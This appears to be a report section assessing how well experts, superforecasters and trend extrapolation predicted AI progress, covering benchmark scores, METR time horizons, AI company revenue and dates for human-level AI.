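The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, FRI asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

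The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The record for a single model therefore rose from one to five, while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose from three to five. This was rapid progress, but a forecaster who had counted all the problems solved by the earlier models would have been less surprised.

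In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In March 2025 he had published numbers for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. About three were on track by October 2026, and three or four were too slow. He then joined LEAP and made five formal forecasts. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of the five forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and two were much too slow.

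He gives two main reasons. First, in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This rough weighting was reasonable at the time, but it would underestimate progress if the fast trend held and overestimate it if growth slowed again. Second, he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

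His other mistake was to add a steady number of percentage points. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so this method gives forecasts that are too low early in the curve.

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest newsletter around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

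| Test | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Todd's claim that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow is therefore too broad for 2025, when this group came close on most tests and overestimated one. It fits 2026 better, particularly in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard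 problems with known answers and finding something new.

### Plain extrapolation against expert judgement

In FRI's 2022 study, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy substantially. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

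This comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and energy. FRI explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The comparison is good evidence that judgement adds less than experts might hope, but weaker evidence about how well extrapolation works for AI.

Simple methods have been hard to beat elsewhere too. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports and 6% less for film revenues. It adds that organisers deliberately keep sports contests even, which may leave little for a better forecaster to predict.

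LEAP's questions on METR's time horizon allow a direct comparison between trend extrapolations and people's forecasts for AI. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The first three rows below extend that record at different rates, assuming the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. The other rows show the forecasts people gave.

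| Method | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months, the original trend | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days, METR's January figure for models since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's November figure | 7.5 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Naam read METR's chart as showing four hours, but the difference shifts a date at the fast rate by only about six weeks. The panel's medians almost exactly matched the old trend, and AI nearly reached them with more than seven months left. Anyone who extended METR's January figure would have done better, although the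 November figure did not exist yet.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Starting from 1.5 hours, it would get there in September 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. If the experts' two answers describe a single path, the horizon doubles only about once every three years after 2026. But an expert who thinks a stall is about as likely as continued growth could forecast fast growth this year and still give a very late median date for eight hours, so the two answers may not describe a single path.

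Extrapolating past growth did not always produce accurate forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an old starting value. Many of them extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which Epoch AI calculates would have given at most $19.2 billion even from a current starting value.

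AI companies' revenue grew even faster in 2026 than in 2025, when it rose about 4.8-fold. Extending the 2025 trend would have given $66 billion to $75 billion in July 2026. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by then, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year. The AI 2027 scenario put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

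Results also depend on where the forecaster starts the trend line. The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2024 was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% just after. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%. Because test scores follow an S-curve, the forecaster can measure growth in odds, which rose 34-fold from the first starting point and 2.2-fold from the second. Extending those rates by nine months gives scores of about 90% and 55%, respectively. The actual score was 94%, closer to the first forecast, but in December 2025 a careful analyst could easily have discarded the 2% as outdated.

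### Dates for human-level AI

Predicted dates for human-level AI have been getting earlier for years. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, was about 50 years away in 2020. By early 2026 it was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029. These figures come from a brief news article and are comparable only if the question forecasters answered stayed roughly the same.

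AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, asking for the year in which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the answers:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The same researchers gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2098, 56 years after their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. AI Impacts doesn't know why the two answers differ so much. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the researchers probably didn't base both dates on one consistent picture of the future.

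The latest survey was also old by the time AI Impacts published it in September 2026, and only 10% of the invited researchers had replied. All those invited had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the top AI companies, because those companies now publish less in those venues.

If forecasters use all their information, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Anyone who expects to raise the probability of an event next year should raise it now. Each year that passes without human-level AI should, on its own, push the forecast date later. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that forecasters kept giving too little weight to recent growth, although a series of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

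LEAP's 2026 forecasts give later dates than those of AI Impacts, although LEAP's definition is in one way easier to meet because it excludes physical work. LEAP asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median year of 2050.

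This 2050 is a conditional date, so it needs the weighting formula too. The chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

Experts gave a 20% chance that the milestone won't arrive this century. Assuming it does, they gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, which makes 40% and 60% overall. A straight line between those two overall probabilities reaches 50% around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from many people, but quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date leaves out the chance that the milestone won't arrive this century.

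### What a short, fast record can establish

Almost all of these scores come from one period of rapid progress. The four AI outcomes in FRI's 2022 study were related, since the same better models improved several of them at once. Optimism about AI would have been enough to make a forecaster look skilled on all four. If the trend had stalled in 2025, the cautious forecasters would have scored well with the same reasoning they used.

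Forecasters sometimes expect technology to advance faster than it does. In the 2022 study, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Moving every technology forecast earlier would have made the hydrogen and carbon removal forecasts less accurate, though it would have improved the AI forecasts.

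Bold public predictions have a poor record even within AI. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website by AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five predictions by September 2026 and judged four wrong, including Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth was the mathematics gold medal, which superforecasters had considered very unlikely. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

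In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, so this forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the forecast in more concrete terms and is sceptical of it.

Forecasting questions also favour extrapolation. Forecasters need a number that someone will publish on a known date, so they ask about test scores, which have smooth histories and which developers work to improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats agreement between independent trend lines as a reason for more confidence. But most AI tests measure the same few models, so their trends are far from independent.

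The writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the lack of faster economic growth and large job losses more puzzling. Todd agrees that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, but notes that most forecasters, himself included, didn't expect them yet. Revenue partly answers Hanania, since it shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it, but it would have to be far more than $100 billion a year to show up clearly in world economic growth. A forecast of economic change therefore needs another conditional probability, that of economic change given AI progress, and the benchmark record offers almost no evidence for estimating it.

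All this gives some support to a long-run outside view, which starts from how similar developments usually went instead of from the latest data. On that view, AI will most likely resemble earlier major technologies, and LEAP's experts lean this way. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will fall in the highest category, which includes the rise of humans.

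An outside view of the trend itself is less pessimistic. Suppose we know only that a trend has lasted T years, and that today is equally likely to be any moment in its life. The chance that it lasts at least another t years is then

T / (T + t).

The fast trend in AI capabilities is nearly three years old. By this rule, it has about an 86% chance of lasting another half year but only a 50% chance of lasting another three years. The rule probably overstates these chances, because people chose the starting date after noticing the acceleration. Still, it suggests that the 45% in the first example may be too low for spring 2027, and that forecasts for 2030 should give much more weight to a change in the trend.

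We can't use forecasters' past accuracy to decide which long-run view to trust. FRI found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on its short-run questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can predict the same test scores for next year but interpret them so differently that they disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.
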